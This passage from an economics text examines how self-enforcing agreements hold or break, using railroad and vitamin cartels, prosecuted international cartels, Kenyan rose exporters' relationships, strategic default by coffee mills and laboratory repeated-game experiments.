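| 1885 | 0.67 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 50 | 105 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The railroads also carried the most grain in those years, but low rates could have attracted it. The length of time that ice closed the straits is better evidence because the railroads could not affect it. The straits were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed as long in 1883 as in 1884, yet only 1884 had a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner explain the difference by the 1883 harvest, which was 12 percent smaller. But 1881 had by far the smallest harvest of the seven years and still had a severe price war. With two measures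 of demand and only seven years, it is too easy to explain each exception by whichever measure fits.

Porter expected price wars to follow unexpectedly low demand, as in his model with Green. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, the unexplained movements in his data did not support this. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) reexamined the same cartel, adapting both theories to it and allowing for secret price cuts. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory.

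*Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) suggests a cause that a comparison of these theories could miss. The railroads knew that demand would fall when the lakes opened. In the paper's model, the cartel cannot keep the monopoly price before such a fall and may have to lower its official rate as the date approaches. Lobato and Walsh found that the number of weeks before the opening helped to explain reductions in the official rate, as did unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms. Lowering the rate before an expected fall in demand matches the falling phase of the cycle above, and the railroads did it by agreement rather than by breaching their terms.

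*The JEC Revisited* attributes the breakdowns to the railroads' heavy debts, which made them less patient. Express companies of the same period had no debt, and their cartel never broke down. This comparison covers only two cartels in different businesses, but it suggests that a price war in a year of high demand may have more to do with δ than with the temptation. The railroad records show that cooperation stopped and restarted, but they do not establish the cause.

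### The vitamin cartels

Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated the self-enforcement constraint itself. Around 1990, the Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other manufacturers formed cartels in 16 vitamin markets. Six of these cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten lasted until the authorities intervened. Igami and Sugaya used court records of Roche's costs, the firms' sales and their meetings to calculate, for four of the vitamins, what each member would earn by keeping the agreement, by cheating, and by competing after the agreement broke down.

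The members met every three months to compare their sales with official trade statistics, so Igami and Sugaya assumed that a member could cheat for three months before the others responded. They estimated that the vitamin C cartel's incentive to continue had probably become negative by 1995, the year it collapsed. The incentive was positive throughout for the vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene cartels, which lasted until 1999.

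Chinese manufacturers had entered the vitamin C market with a cheaper process, and demand was no longer growing as it had. In Igami and Sugaya's simulations, the cartel would have survived either change alone, but not both. "When the future doesn't look so good, it's hard for collusion to survive," Sugaya told Stanford Graduate School of Business for *Collusion Course*. The cartel broke because cooperation had become less valuable, without a boom to make cheating more profitable.

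Roche also went from having the least reason of the four firms to cheat in the early years to having the most by 1995. It could make vitamin C for $3 to $5 a kilogram less than its partners, at a time when the price ranged from about $9 to $18. As the market left to the four firms shrank, Roche could have won a growing share of it by competing, but each firm's quota was a fixed share based on its sales before the cartel. Dividing the quotas differently could have helped, but the largest members had resisted reopening them because they feared the bargaining would never end.

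The speed of detection also mattered. On these estimates, the vitamin C cartel could not have worked if the firms had needed 12 months instead of three to discover cheating. Cutting the delay to one month would have helped only slightly.

The result depends on the discount factor. Igami and Sugaya used an annual δ of 0.8 because a lower one would have made the vitamin C cartel unstable almost from the start, and a higher one could have made it stable throughout. They chose the value to fit the collapse, so the model's date for the collapse is not an independent prediction. The other three cartels provide a better test, since the same δ correctly implies that they would last, but the four cases include only one collapse.

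The firms' expectations also matter. Igami and Sugaya assumed that the members foresaw changes in demand but expected Chinese output to stay at its latest known level. The cartel's planning minutes support this, since its 1995 quotas assumed no further growth in Chinese output. The model implies that the members would never have formed the cartel if they had foreseen how fast Chinese output would grow.

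### What ends the cartels that get caught

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of them. About one in six broke up before the authorities stepped in, because of cheating or competition from outsiders. Levenstein and Suslow counted cheating as the main cause in only six cases. One of these, a cartel in the pesticide aluminium phosphide, lasted 11 months before a member charged far less than the agreed price.

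Many other cartels survived some cheating. Members usually tolerated small breaches or punished them lightly, which does not fit a model in which any breach ends cooperation permanently. In the European cartel for insulated heating pipes, the producer Løgstør rejected the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. Prices in major markets fell by 20 percent, but the firms kept meeting.

About a third of the cartels had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short of their quotas. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had far exceeded its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such rules were less likely to break up, while those that carried out punishments were more likely to. The threat of punishment may still help hold a cartel together, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out and a cartel that is already failing will have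 more breaches to punish.

Large customers can tempt cartel members to cheat, as a boom does, because one secret discount may win a large part of the market. The economist George Stigler made this argument in 1964, and Dick (1996) found that American export cartels were less stable when they sold to a few large national markets. Yet a large buyer may prefer to protect the cartel. In the Netherlands, major road builders joined their bitumen suppliers in a scheme that gave smaller builders a worse discount. This advantage over their competitors made the high price easier for the large builders to accept.

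Studies disagree about which business cycle conditions most endanger cartels. Levenstein and Suslow report that the export cartels Dick studied, which operated between 1918 and 1965, failed more often in downturns that firms could anticipate. Marquez (1994) found that rapid growth in demand made cartels less stable, and Suslow (2005) found that large swings in either direction made them end sooner. The Great Depression and the Second World War dominated all these results. Neither is a good test of a temporary rise in demand, because both changed far more than sales.

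The evidence on patience is also mixed. In the international sample, cartels were more fragile when a member was close to bankruptcy, but market interest rates had no clear effect. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) examines more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In that larger sample, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

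All these records leave out cartels that nobody discovered. Cartels that collapse within a few months may never attract attention, and their absence probably makes averages from prosecuted cases overstate how long cartels last. Successful cartels may also be missing, because firms in a concentrated industry can sometimes keep prices high without meetings that leave evidence, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. The date of a breakup is also uncertain, because investigators can see that firms were still negotiating but not always whether they were still raising prices.

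The recorded reason for a cartel's end can also be misleading. Authorities offer immunity to the first member that confesses, so a case attributed to antitrust action may have begun with a member that no longer found the cartel worth keeping. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already involved in the vitamins case, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal-feed additive. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel and was expanding, so the agreement no longer had much effect on the price. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a second cartel, in the chemical methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

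## Supply relationships when the market price jumps

Cartel members hide their price cuts, so researchers usually have to estimate what a cheater stood to gain. A supplier's temptation to sell elsewhere can be easier to measure if its goods also trade on an open market. A researcher can then compare the price the supplier agreed with its customer to the spot price, which is the current market price for immediate delivery.

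Economists have made this comparison for Kenyan roses and for coffee from 24 countries. Courts are of little use in either trade. Rose exporters know months ahead when they will be most tempted, while the coffee sellers faced price rises that traders had not expected.

### Roses for Valentine's Day

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses customs records from 2004 to 2008 to study how 56 Kenyan rose exporters dealt with 71 foreign buyers, typically wholesalers. An exporter and a buyer agree on a plan at the start of each season in August, usually with a price fixed for the year. Of 74 producers in a survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality or delivery dates. A fuller contract would not help much, because roses spoil quickly. A buyer who does not want to pay can say that the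 roses arrived in bad condition, and the exporter cannot prove otherwise.

Exporters can also send roses to the Dutch flower auctions, which inspect the flowers and collect payment from the buyers. Even exporters that sell almost everything to regular customers commonly keep an account there. Auction prices climb before Valentine's Day and Mother's Day, while prices between regular partners move much less. An exporter can therefore expect the roses meant for its regular customer to fetch more at auction every February.

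Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* gives the example of a farm that sells roses to a European florist for $10,000 when they would have fetched $25,000 at auction. The farm has resisted a temptation of $15,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to it. The florist is also tempted, because it could take the roses and refuse to pay. If it pays, the relationship must be worth at least $10,000 to the florist.

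The relationship is therefore worth at least $25,000 to the farm and the florist together, which is what the roses would have fetched at auction. The agreed price doesn't affect this total. If the agreed price had been $12,000, the florist's temptation would have been $12,000 and the farm's $13,000. The bonus cancelled in the same way when Malcomson added the buyer's and the supplier's conditions. A researcher needs only the volume shipped and the auction price to find this lower bound.

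For each relationship, Macchiavello and Morjaria found the week of the season when the shipment was worth most at auction prices. That was the week of Valentine's Day for about 40 percent of relationships. The median pair traded about twice its usual volume in its peak week. In the last full season before violence broke out in Kenya in early 2008, the peak shipment was worth on average 384 percent of the relationship's average weekly revenue. The lower bound averaged 270 percent of weekly revenue for the buyer and 161 percent for the exporter. These add up to more than 384 percent, apparently because the exporter's temptation counts as zero rather than negative when the agreed price was above the auction price.

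An exporter can resist a temptation of this size without being unusually loyal. If its weekly discount factor δ is 0.99, its breaking point is 99 times its weekly surplus, so a surplus of about 1.6 percent of weekly revenue is enough to resist a temptation of 161 percent. Microeconomic Insights reports that the average relationship is worth at least 20 percent of yearly turnover. That figure must come from a different calculation, because 384 percent of one week's revenue is only about 7 percent of a year's.

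The bounds assume that a party can cheat for one week before the other ends the relationship. If the exporter could divert two weeks of shipments before the buyer responded, it resisted a larger temptation than estimated. The bounds also assume that the roses would have sold at auction for the average price for their size. The customs records give the weight of the roses but not the variety, so an exporter that grew a special variety for one customer may have had less to gain at auction than estimated.

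### Whether the partners trade as much as they can

A relationship might have survived more temptation than the lower bound, so Macchiavello and Morjaria tested whether the partners were already trading as much as the self-enforcement constraint allows.

Suppose a buyer and seller's future together is worth a combined $30,000 to them. When roses fetch 50 cents a stem at auction, they can trade at most 60,000 stems in the peak week without one of them wanting to renege. If the auction price rises to 60 cents, the limit falls to 50,000 stems. The limit is always $30,000 worth of roses at the auction price, so if they are trading close to it, each 1 percent rise in the price should reduce their volume by about 1 percent. A pair whose future is worth $100,000 could trade 60,000 stems at either price.

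Economists call the ratio of the two percentage changes an elasticity. The constraint implies an elasticity of −1 for pairs at their limit and 0 for pairs well below it. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated −0.936, with a standard error of 0.371. They used 430 observations from three seasons and compared each relationship with itself in other years, controlling for the time of year and for anything that affected all exporters in a given season. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates between −0.82 and −1.18. The agreed price did not clearly respond to the auction price. The theory also predicts this, because a higher agreed price would reduce the exporter's temptation to break the agreement but increase the buyer's.

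The partners seem to have protected their agreements by trading less when the temptation to break them was high, much as a cartel can lower its price in a boom. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks with high auction prices than in other weeks.

The estimate is close to −1 but imprecise. Its standard error is 0.371, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.7. Volumes may also fall for a reason unrelated to temptation. Some partners leave as much as a fifth of their orders to be arranged during the season, and a buyer that can manage with fewer roses may willingly let the exporter sell the rest at auction when prices are high. Macchiavello and Morjaria rule this out in their model by assuming that the buyer wants a fixed quantity.

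The choice of peak week may also have pushed the estimate towards −1. The peak was the week in which price times volume was highest. A week with a low auction price can be the peak only if its volume was large, so the chosen weeks may show a negative link between price and volume even if the partners never adjusted their orders to the price.

### Which customers came first in 2008

In the rose data, among pairs that traded in all three seasons, a doubling in the number of past shipments went with an increase of about 50 percent in the lower bound on the relationship's value. Because these pairs all lasted, the increase cannot have come from weak relationships dropping out of the sample. This does not fit Levin's stationarity result, which implies that a relationship between partners who know each other's type should be worth as much in its first year as in its fifth.

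Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute the increase to learning. In their model, some exporters are prone to delivery failures, perhaps because their cold stores break down or their staff pack badly. At first, neither partner knows whether the exporter is one of these. Each good delivery makes both more confident that the exporter is reliable, so the relationship becomes more valuable and they can trade more.

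In this model, the buyer learns whether the exporter is competent but not whether it is honest. A long-standing partner may still resist a larger temptation than a new one because it has more to lose.

Ethnic violence after Kenya's disputed presidential election at the end of December 2007 allowed a test of this explanation. It spread through parts of the country in January, a few weeks before Valentine's Day. Farms in the affected regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing, and they could replace only about 5 percent of the missing workers. None of the 74 producers in the survey had expected the violence. Farms that could not fill every order had to decide which customers to supply first.

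Farms in the conflict region mostly protected their regular buyers. Auction prices at the time were higher than what most regular buyers paid, yet these farms cut their sales at auction by about 50 percent and their deliveries to regular buyers by only about 16 percent. To keep deliveries going, some set up camps where workers could stay safely, and many paid more for overtime. Farms that sold only at auction lost a share of their workers about 40 percentage points larger than comparable farms that sold only to regular buyers, though the comparison included only 42 farms.

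Macchiavello and Morjaria compared regular buyers from the same farm by the share of their normal volume that they received in the week of the violence. This share rose with the number of past shipments up to about 500 and then fell. On their fitted curve, the share was about 50 percentage points higher for a buyer with 500 past shipments than for a brand-new one, while a buyer with 1,000 received no larger a share than the new one. They found no such pattern in the regions that the violence did not reach. About a quarter of the relationships in the conflict region were past the peak.

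According to the model, a new relationship was not yet worth much effort, and an old customer already knew that the farm was reliable. The old customer would blame the violence for a missed shipment and keep buying. A customer in between might have taken a missed shipment as a sign of a bad supplier. So farms first served the valuable customers who were not yet sure the farm was reliable.

A long record made the relationship more valuable, but it also reduced the penalty for a single failure. The longest-standing customers were the most forgiving, so they were the ones who had to wait. A supplier could also choose them for a deliberate breach if it could pass the breach off as an accident.

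Alternatively, old partners may have understood that each would accept losses when the other was in trouble. Macchiavello and Morjaria think this less likely, because the more valuable relationships generally received more reliable deliveries and buyers did not pay extra during the violence. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too, since only 94 of the relationships were with farms in the conflict region. Of these, 16 did not survive into the next season, compared with 8 of the 95 elsewhere.

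### Coffee at a fixed price

Rose exporters that failed to deliver in January 2008 had usually lost their workers. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello (2019) looked for sellers who defaulted strategically, meaning that they could have fulfilled their contracts but broke them because doing so was more profitable.

The study covers coffee-washing mills, which buy freshly picked coffee cherries from farmers and process them for export. Before the harvest, a mill signs contracts with foreign buyers for delivery some months later. A specialised lender then advances the mill 40 to 70 percent of the contracts' value to pay the farmers. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly. The data cover 967 such loans to 272 mills. The mills were large by local standards, with average sales of more than $3.5 million worth of coffee a year.

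The contracts are written and formal, but buyers told the researchers that they are almost impossible to enforce against a mill abroad. A mill that sells the contracted coffee to someone else mainly risks losing the buyer and the lender.

The mills used two kinds of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer and the mill settle the price when they sign. Under an indexed contract, the mill receives the world price at delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount. Suppose a mill agrees in March to deliver 100,000 pounds of coffee in November, and the November price is $2.25 a pound. If the contract fixed the price at $1.50, the mill can gain $75,000 by selling to another buyer. If the contract was indexed, its buyer already pays about $2.25, so the mill has nothing to gain by selling elsewhere.

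A researcher also has to know whether the parties expected the price to rise. If everyone in March had expected $2.25, the mill and the buyer would have agreed on a price near that, and there would be little temptation in November. Blouin and Macchiavello took the expected price from the futures market, where traders agree on prices for coffee to be delivered later. For each contract, they divided the actual price at delivery by the price the futures market had given for that date when the contract was signed. In the example, if the March futures price was $1.50, the actual price of $2.25 gives a ratio of 1.5, a surprise of 50 percent.

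On fixed-price contracts, an unexpected 10 percent rise in the market price was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in the default rate, which averaged 12.7 percent. There was no clear effect on indexed contracts. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between mills and between buyers, and comparing only contracts signed in the same month gave a similar result for fixed-price contracts.

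Defaults increased mainly where the price was 50 to 80 percent above expectations. When Blouin and Macchiavello left out the quarter of contracts with the largest surprises, the estimate was still positive but no longer distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea of a breaking point, since a mill that values its relationships should honor its contracts after small surprises and default only after large ones. The evidence therefore also depends heavily on the few periods in which the world price rose that far.

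The data show no sign that buyers walked away when the price fell, although they might have been expected to. Blouin and Macchiavello attribute this mainly to hedging, in which a buyer takes an offsetting position in the futures market. A hedged buyer that refuses a delivery may be unable to meet other obligations, which courts do enforce. The lender may also have financed several of the buyer's suppliers, so a buyer that cheated one could have lost the others.

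### Unable or unwilling

A mill on a fixed-price contract may default after a price rise because it cannot afford to deliver. When the world price rises, farmers ask more for their cherries. A mill that promised coffee at $1.50 a pound and now has to pay farmers nearly $2 for the cherries in each pound may run out of money before it can fill the order. A mill on an indexed contract would receive more for its coffee and could pay the farmers. A difference in default rates between the two kinds of contract therefore does not prove that any mill defaulted by choice.

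Blouin and Macchiavello dealt with this by looking only at price rises after the harvest. Mills made more than 90 percent of their payments to farmers during the harvest, but about half of deliveries came due later. By then a mill had bought and paid for its coffee, so a higher price could only help it. The researchers compared contracts due shortly before a weekly jump of at least 3 percent in the world price with contracts due shortly after.

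| Contracts compared | Default rate if due before the jump | Change if due after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, after harvest, within one week | 0.5% | +11.8 points |
| Fixed price, after harvest, within two weeks | 5.5% | +14.3 points |
| Fixed price, after harvest, within three weeks | 7.4% | +10.5 points |
| Indexed price, after harvest, within two weeks | 6.5% | −0.5 points |
| Fixed price, during harvest, within two weeks | 9.1% | +4.4 points |

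Only the first three changes are larger than chance would easily produce. They are good evidence that some mills had the coffee and sold it elsewhere, but their size is harder to believe. On the earlier estimate, a price rise of 3 percent should add about one point to the default rate, not ten or more. Many jumps were larger than 3 percent, and earlier rises may already have brought some mills close to their breaking points. But the one-week comparison has only 70 contracts and the two-week one 123, so a few mills could have changed the results a lot.

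The cause of a price rise also affects how to interpret a missed delivery. A frost in Brazil can raise the world coffee price just as a mill in Costa Rica is deciding whether to deliver, without harming the Costa Rican crop. If the mill then fails to deliver, temptation is a likely explanation. When the crop fails in the mill's own region, the price rises and the mill runs short at the same time, so its missed deliveries are weak evidence of whether it would have delivered if it had enough coffee.

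Sellers sometimes sell goods elsewhere without breaking a promise. Kenyan rose exporters' agreements do not require them to sell everything to one buyer, and they may auction whatever is left after filling their orders. High auction sales in February are a breach only if a regular buyer received less than it had ordered, which a researcher cannot determine just from where the roses were sold.

A mill can also breach a contract without the breach showing in the delivery record. Several coffee buyers said that mills ask to renegotiate fixed-price contracts when the market rises. One said he accepts most of the time, because enforcing the contract is almost impossible and dropping the mill is not always a good choice. The coffee then arrives and the loan is repaid on time, but the mill has used the threat of default to get a better price, which Klein would call a hold-up.

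Blouin and Macchiavello's data came from the lender, so they could not see deliveries. They counted a loan as a default if it was unpaid or at least 90 days late. This measure includes some mills that were merely slow to pay, and it misses mills that sold their coffee to someone else but repaid the lender on time. In 12 percent of cases, the mill itself or a different buyer made the payment on time. Surprise price rises were still linked to default on fixed-price contracts when those cases were also counted as defaults.

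They estimate that between 42 and 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic. Mills defaulted on 14.5 percent of contracts when the market price at delivery was higher than expected, and on 6.8 percent of the others. The upper estimate is this 7.7-point difference divided by the overall default rate of 13 percent, which assumes that the whole difference was strategic. Some mills may have defaulted when the price was high because their costs had gone up, so the true share is probably lower.

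The lower figure comes from the price jumps after harvest. Blouin and Macchiavello calculated that up to 65 percent of the defaults that followed weekly rises of 1 to 3 percent were strategic, and that such a rise occurred for about 64 percent of loans. Multiplying the two gives 42 percent. They treat this as a minimum because it assumes that rises outside that range caused no strategic default. The lower and upper figures differ because they rest on different assumptions, and neither allows for chance errors in the underlying estimates.

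Thirteen percent of fixed-price contracts defaulted, about half of them strategically, so strategic default affected between 5 and 8 percent of all fixed-price contracts. The great majority of mills delivered, including many that could have earned more elsewhere.

### What the coffee relationships were worth

Mills that defaulted were about 8 percentage points less likely to receive another loan from the same lender, though that estimate is imprecise. Mills that defaulted after a surprise price rise were less likely to borrow again than mills that defaulted at other times. The lender therefore seems to have distinguished between mills in trouble and mills that had found a better offer. Almost all the defaulting mills were still in business years later, so most were probably not close to bankruptcy when they defaulted, although the extra income from defaulting may have kept some open.

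The causation could also run the other way. A mill that already expected to lose its buyer or lender had less reason to deliver, just as a firm has no reason to cooperate in the last round of a repeated game. Blouin and Macchiavello think punishment is the better explanation, because the relationship ended more often when an unexpected price rise had prompted the default. But they cannot tell whether the lender was carrying out a threat or had concluded that the mill was unreliable.

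Mills that had worked longer with their buyer and lender responded less to surprise price rises, as the theory of relational contracts predicts. The longer history may not be the cause, because buyers and lenders also tend to keep the mills that were reliable from the start.

Blouin and Macchiavello valued the relationships using a model of how mills, buyers and lenders choose their terms. In the model, a lender that fears default charges more interest, and a buyer that fears it insists on an indexed contract. They estimated the relationship value that would explain both the interest rate and the type of contract. For the median loan, the mill's relationships with its buyer and lender were worth 44 percent of the sales contract. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Relationships for Financing in the International Coffee Market* reports 44 percent as the average, but the average was 158 percent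 because a minority of relationships were worth far more than the rest. A quarter were worth no more than 34 percent of the contract.

The 44 percent may overstate how large a temptation these relationships could survive, because the model assumes that a mill that defaults also keeps the money it borrowed. In practice, nearly every mill eventually repaid its loan. If mills could not have kept the money, they had less to gain from defaulting, and a less valuable relationship would have been enough to make them deliver. Blouin and Macchiavello say the most cautious estimate would subtract the loan from the value of the relationship. Since the loans covered 40 to 70 percent of the contract, this would leave little or nothing of the median 44 percent.

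The possibility of default reduced mills' output even when nobody defaulted. In the model, a mill whose relationships are worth little does better with an indexed contract, which removes the temptation to default but exposes the mill to falling prices. A risk-averse mill therefore buys less coffee from farmers. Other mills keep a fixed price but cannot borrow as much as they could use. The average mill produced about 16 percent less than it would have if courts could enforce the contracts. Counting broken agreements misses these losses because the parties had already adjusted their terms to avoid a breach.

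### What the surviving relationships leave out

Researchers are more likely to observe relationships that lasted. Suppose 100 exporters face a temptation of $15,000 every February. Half have a breaking point of $10,000 and the other half $40,000. The exporters with the lower breaking point renege in the first February and lose their customers. A researcher who arrives a few years later finds 50 relationships that have each survived this temptation several times. The researcher may wrongly conclude that exporters in general can resist $15,000, because the half that could not are missing from the data. The researcher also cannot tell from the data that all the remaining relationships would break at $50,000.

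Macchiavello and Morjaria's records show signs of this selection. Among relationships active in the 2006–07 season, those that ended before the violence had lower estimated values than those that lasted until it began. The average of 384 percent also covers only established pairs, which had traded at least 20 times in the 20 weeks before the violence, so it probably overstates the temptation a new relationship could resist. The records do not show why some relationships ended before the violence. Some exporters may have reneged, but some buyers may have found a cheaper supplier or gone out of business.

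A lower bound alone also doesn't show how large a temptation a relationship can survive. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that their bounds become exact if the constraint binds, because the partners are then trading as much as their relationship can support. The case that it binds depends heavily on the estimated elasticity of −0.936. Even if the true average is −1, some pairs may have been well below their limit.

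Relationships did not end more often in weeks when the auction price was high. If every pair had already been facing the largest temptation it could resist, a sudden price rise after the partners had fixed their orders should have broken some agreements. Either the partners changed their orders in time, or many of them could have resisted a larger temptation than they faced.

A mill that delivers when it could have gained $75,000 elsewhere has a breaking point of at least $75,000, while a mill that chooses to default for the same gain has a breaking point below that. With enough cases of both kinds, a researcher can estimate how breaking points vary across mills. Blouin and Macchiavello compared their estimates of relationship values with the range implied by mills' behaviour for loans on fixed-price contracts, and found that the two overlapped considerably. However, they had few defaults,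 and some of those were not strategic.

In the model, partners agree on a fixed price only if their relationship is valuable enough to withstand a strong temptation to default, and weaker partners choose indexed contracts. The fixed-price defaults therefore come from the stronger relationships. If every mill had sold at a fixed price, more of them would probably have defaulted when the market rose. A buyer can learn little about how a mill would behave at a fixed price from its clean record under indexed contracts, because the mill was never tempted to default under them.

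## Laboratory experiments with repeated games

Records of rose and coffee sales don't show how patient the firms were, and they leave out many relationships that failed early. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the temptation, the surplus and the discount factor, and can therefore calculate before play begins the largest temptation, in money, that cooperation can survive. The experimenter also observes every relationship from its first round to its last.

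### Creating an uncertain future

A session lasts an hour or two, which is too short for impatience to matter. Experimenters therefore create a discount factor by having a computer end the game after each round with a fixed probability, which the players know. If the chance of another round is 75 percent, δ is 0.75. Such a game lasts four rounds on average, but nobody knows which round will be the last. Most players understand this fairly well. When the economist Pedro Dal Bó asked his subjects how long such games would last, their guesses averaged 3.81 rounds.

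Roth and Murnighan introduced the method in 1978 and found that a higher chance of another round raised cooperation only modestly. First-round cooperation was 19 percent when that chance was 10.5 percent and 36 percent when it was 89.5 percent. But their subjects played only one game under each condition, against a programmed opponent, and only the best player won a prize.

Later experiments let people play many games, usually with a different partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers to estimate how often people would cooperate under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. They estimate that the same increase in δ raises first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a player's first game and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. People seem to need practice before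 the likely length of a game affects their choices much, as they did in Tingley's experiment.

A longer game might encourage cooperation even if the players knew when it would end. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó compared games with a random ending to games of the same expected length with a known ending, and found more cooperation in the random-ending games. Other experiments have not always found this difference. In a joint analysis of many experiments on games with a known ending, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that cooperation always fell close to zero in the last round.

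The advantage of a random ending may depend on how quickly players can respond. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues studied games in nearly continuous time and found that cooperation was easier to sustain when players knew when the game would end. When players can retaliate almost at once, there is little to gain from cheating until the last moments.

### Why possible cooperation often fails

In the pooled data, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when the temptation was no larger than the breaking point, compared with 14 percent when it was larger. The self-enforcement constraint therefore matters, but about half the players defected even when cooperation could have been self-enforcing.

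In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) varied the temptation and δ in an experiment with 266 students at New York University. Each player earned 25 points a round if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session. At 40 points, the temptation was 10 and each player's surplus was 15. With a δ of 0.5, the breaking point was also 15, which exceeded the temptation, so cooperation could enforce itself. Yet only 26 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

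The subjects' reluctance to cooperate makes sense if they were unsure of their partners. The self-enforcement constraint assumes that the partner will cooperate until someone cheats, so it leaves out the loss from cooperating with someone who always defects. A player who does this gets 12 points in the first round instead of the 25 from defecting, a loss of 13.

Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Let B be the breaking point, D the temptation and L the loss from cooperating with a defector in the first round. Against grim trigger, a player gains B − D by cooperating instead of defecting. Against a constant defector, the player loses L and then defects too. If p is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperation pays when p(B − D) is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

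p > L/(L + B − D).

In the example, cooperating earns 5 points more than defecting against grim trigger and 13 points less against a constant defector. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if a player is more than 13/18, or 72 percent, sure that the partner is playing grim trigger. At a δ of 0.75, the breaking point rises to 45 and the required certainty falls to 27 percent. Game theorists call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of defection, because it measures the range of beliefs for which defecting is better.

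The table applies the formula to this experiment and to a later one that had equivalent payoffs and was run by the same economists. The last column gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

| Points for mutual cooperation | δ | Temptation | Breaking point | Confidence needed | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 18 | 7 | Never worthwhile | 15% |
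| 32 | 0.75 | 18 | 21 | 81% | 20% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 18 | 63 | 22% | 30% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 18 | 133 | 10% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 72% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 10 | 45 | 27% | 53% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 2 | 23 | 38% | 49% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 2 | 69 | 16% | 68% |

From the first row to the second, the breaking point rises from below the temptation to just above it, but cooperation barely increases. Cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for players who have considerable doubt about their partners. This measure is still far from exact, since 70 percent of players defected in the third row, where a player needed to be only 22 percent sure that the partner would cooperate.

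The potential loss also helps to explain differences between experiments with the same constraint. In four designs from the pooled data, δ was 0.75 and the temptation equalled one round's surplus, so the breaking point was three times the temptation. When players who cooperated with a defector lost a quarter of a round's surplus, 59 percent of players cooperated. The share was 54 percent when the loss was half a round's surplus, 40 percent when it was a full round's, and zero when it was eight rounds'. Only 20 people played the last version, and different researchers ran most of these experiments, but the pattern matches the measure's prediction.

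Players also learn from earlier partners how much to trust the next one. In the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, a player whose previous partner had begun by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next. Two groups with identical payoffs can therefore end up cooperating at different rates because one happened to start with more cooperative members.

Having one player move first removes some of the doubt about what the other will do, because the second player sees the first one's choice before responding. *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, by Ghidoni and Suetens, found that this raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. A supplier and manufacturer might get a similar benefit if they agree that one of them will deliver or pay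 first.

### A partner whose response is certain

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the opponent's strategy by telling 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, that they were playing a computer program that used grim trigger. A student earned 75 points a round for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting while the program cooperated, and 30 for mutual defection. The temptation and the surplus were both 45 points, so a student who cared only about points should always defect if δ was below 0.5 and always cooperate if it was above.

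First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a δ of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7. The students responded to δ much more strongly than people usually do when playing each other, which suggests that doubt about the partner holds back cooperation. But almost a quarter of them defected at once when the breaking point was 105, more than twice the temptation. Only two students always made the theoretically best choice across all 24 games.

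Some of the others had misunderstood the game. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting, although the program would never cooperate again. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last and take the 120 points just before the game ended. Duffy and colleagues call this sniping. The chance of another round stayed the same throughout a game, so students had no more reason to defect later than at the start. In a game between two people, sniping could look like a response to a new temptation or to something the partner did.

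These results suggest that the breaking point is only approximate for real people. Some defect when the temptation is well below it and others cooperate when the temptation is above it, because they miscalculate or act on a hunch about when the game will end. A researcher therefore cannot conclude from a single betrayal that the temptation exceeded the value of the relationship.

Kindness seems to explain little of the cooperation between people, at least where cooperation can be an equilibrium. The survey describes an experiment by Dreber and colleagues that compared players' choices with how much money they gave a stranger when they could keep it all. Generous players cooperated more only in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Reuben and Suetens let players make one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated more if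 the round was not the last, as people would if they were protecting future income.

### After a breach

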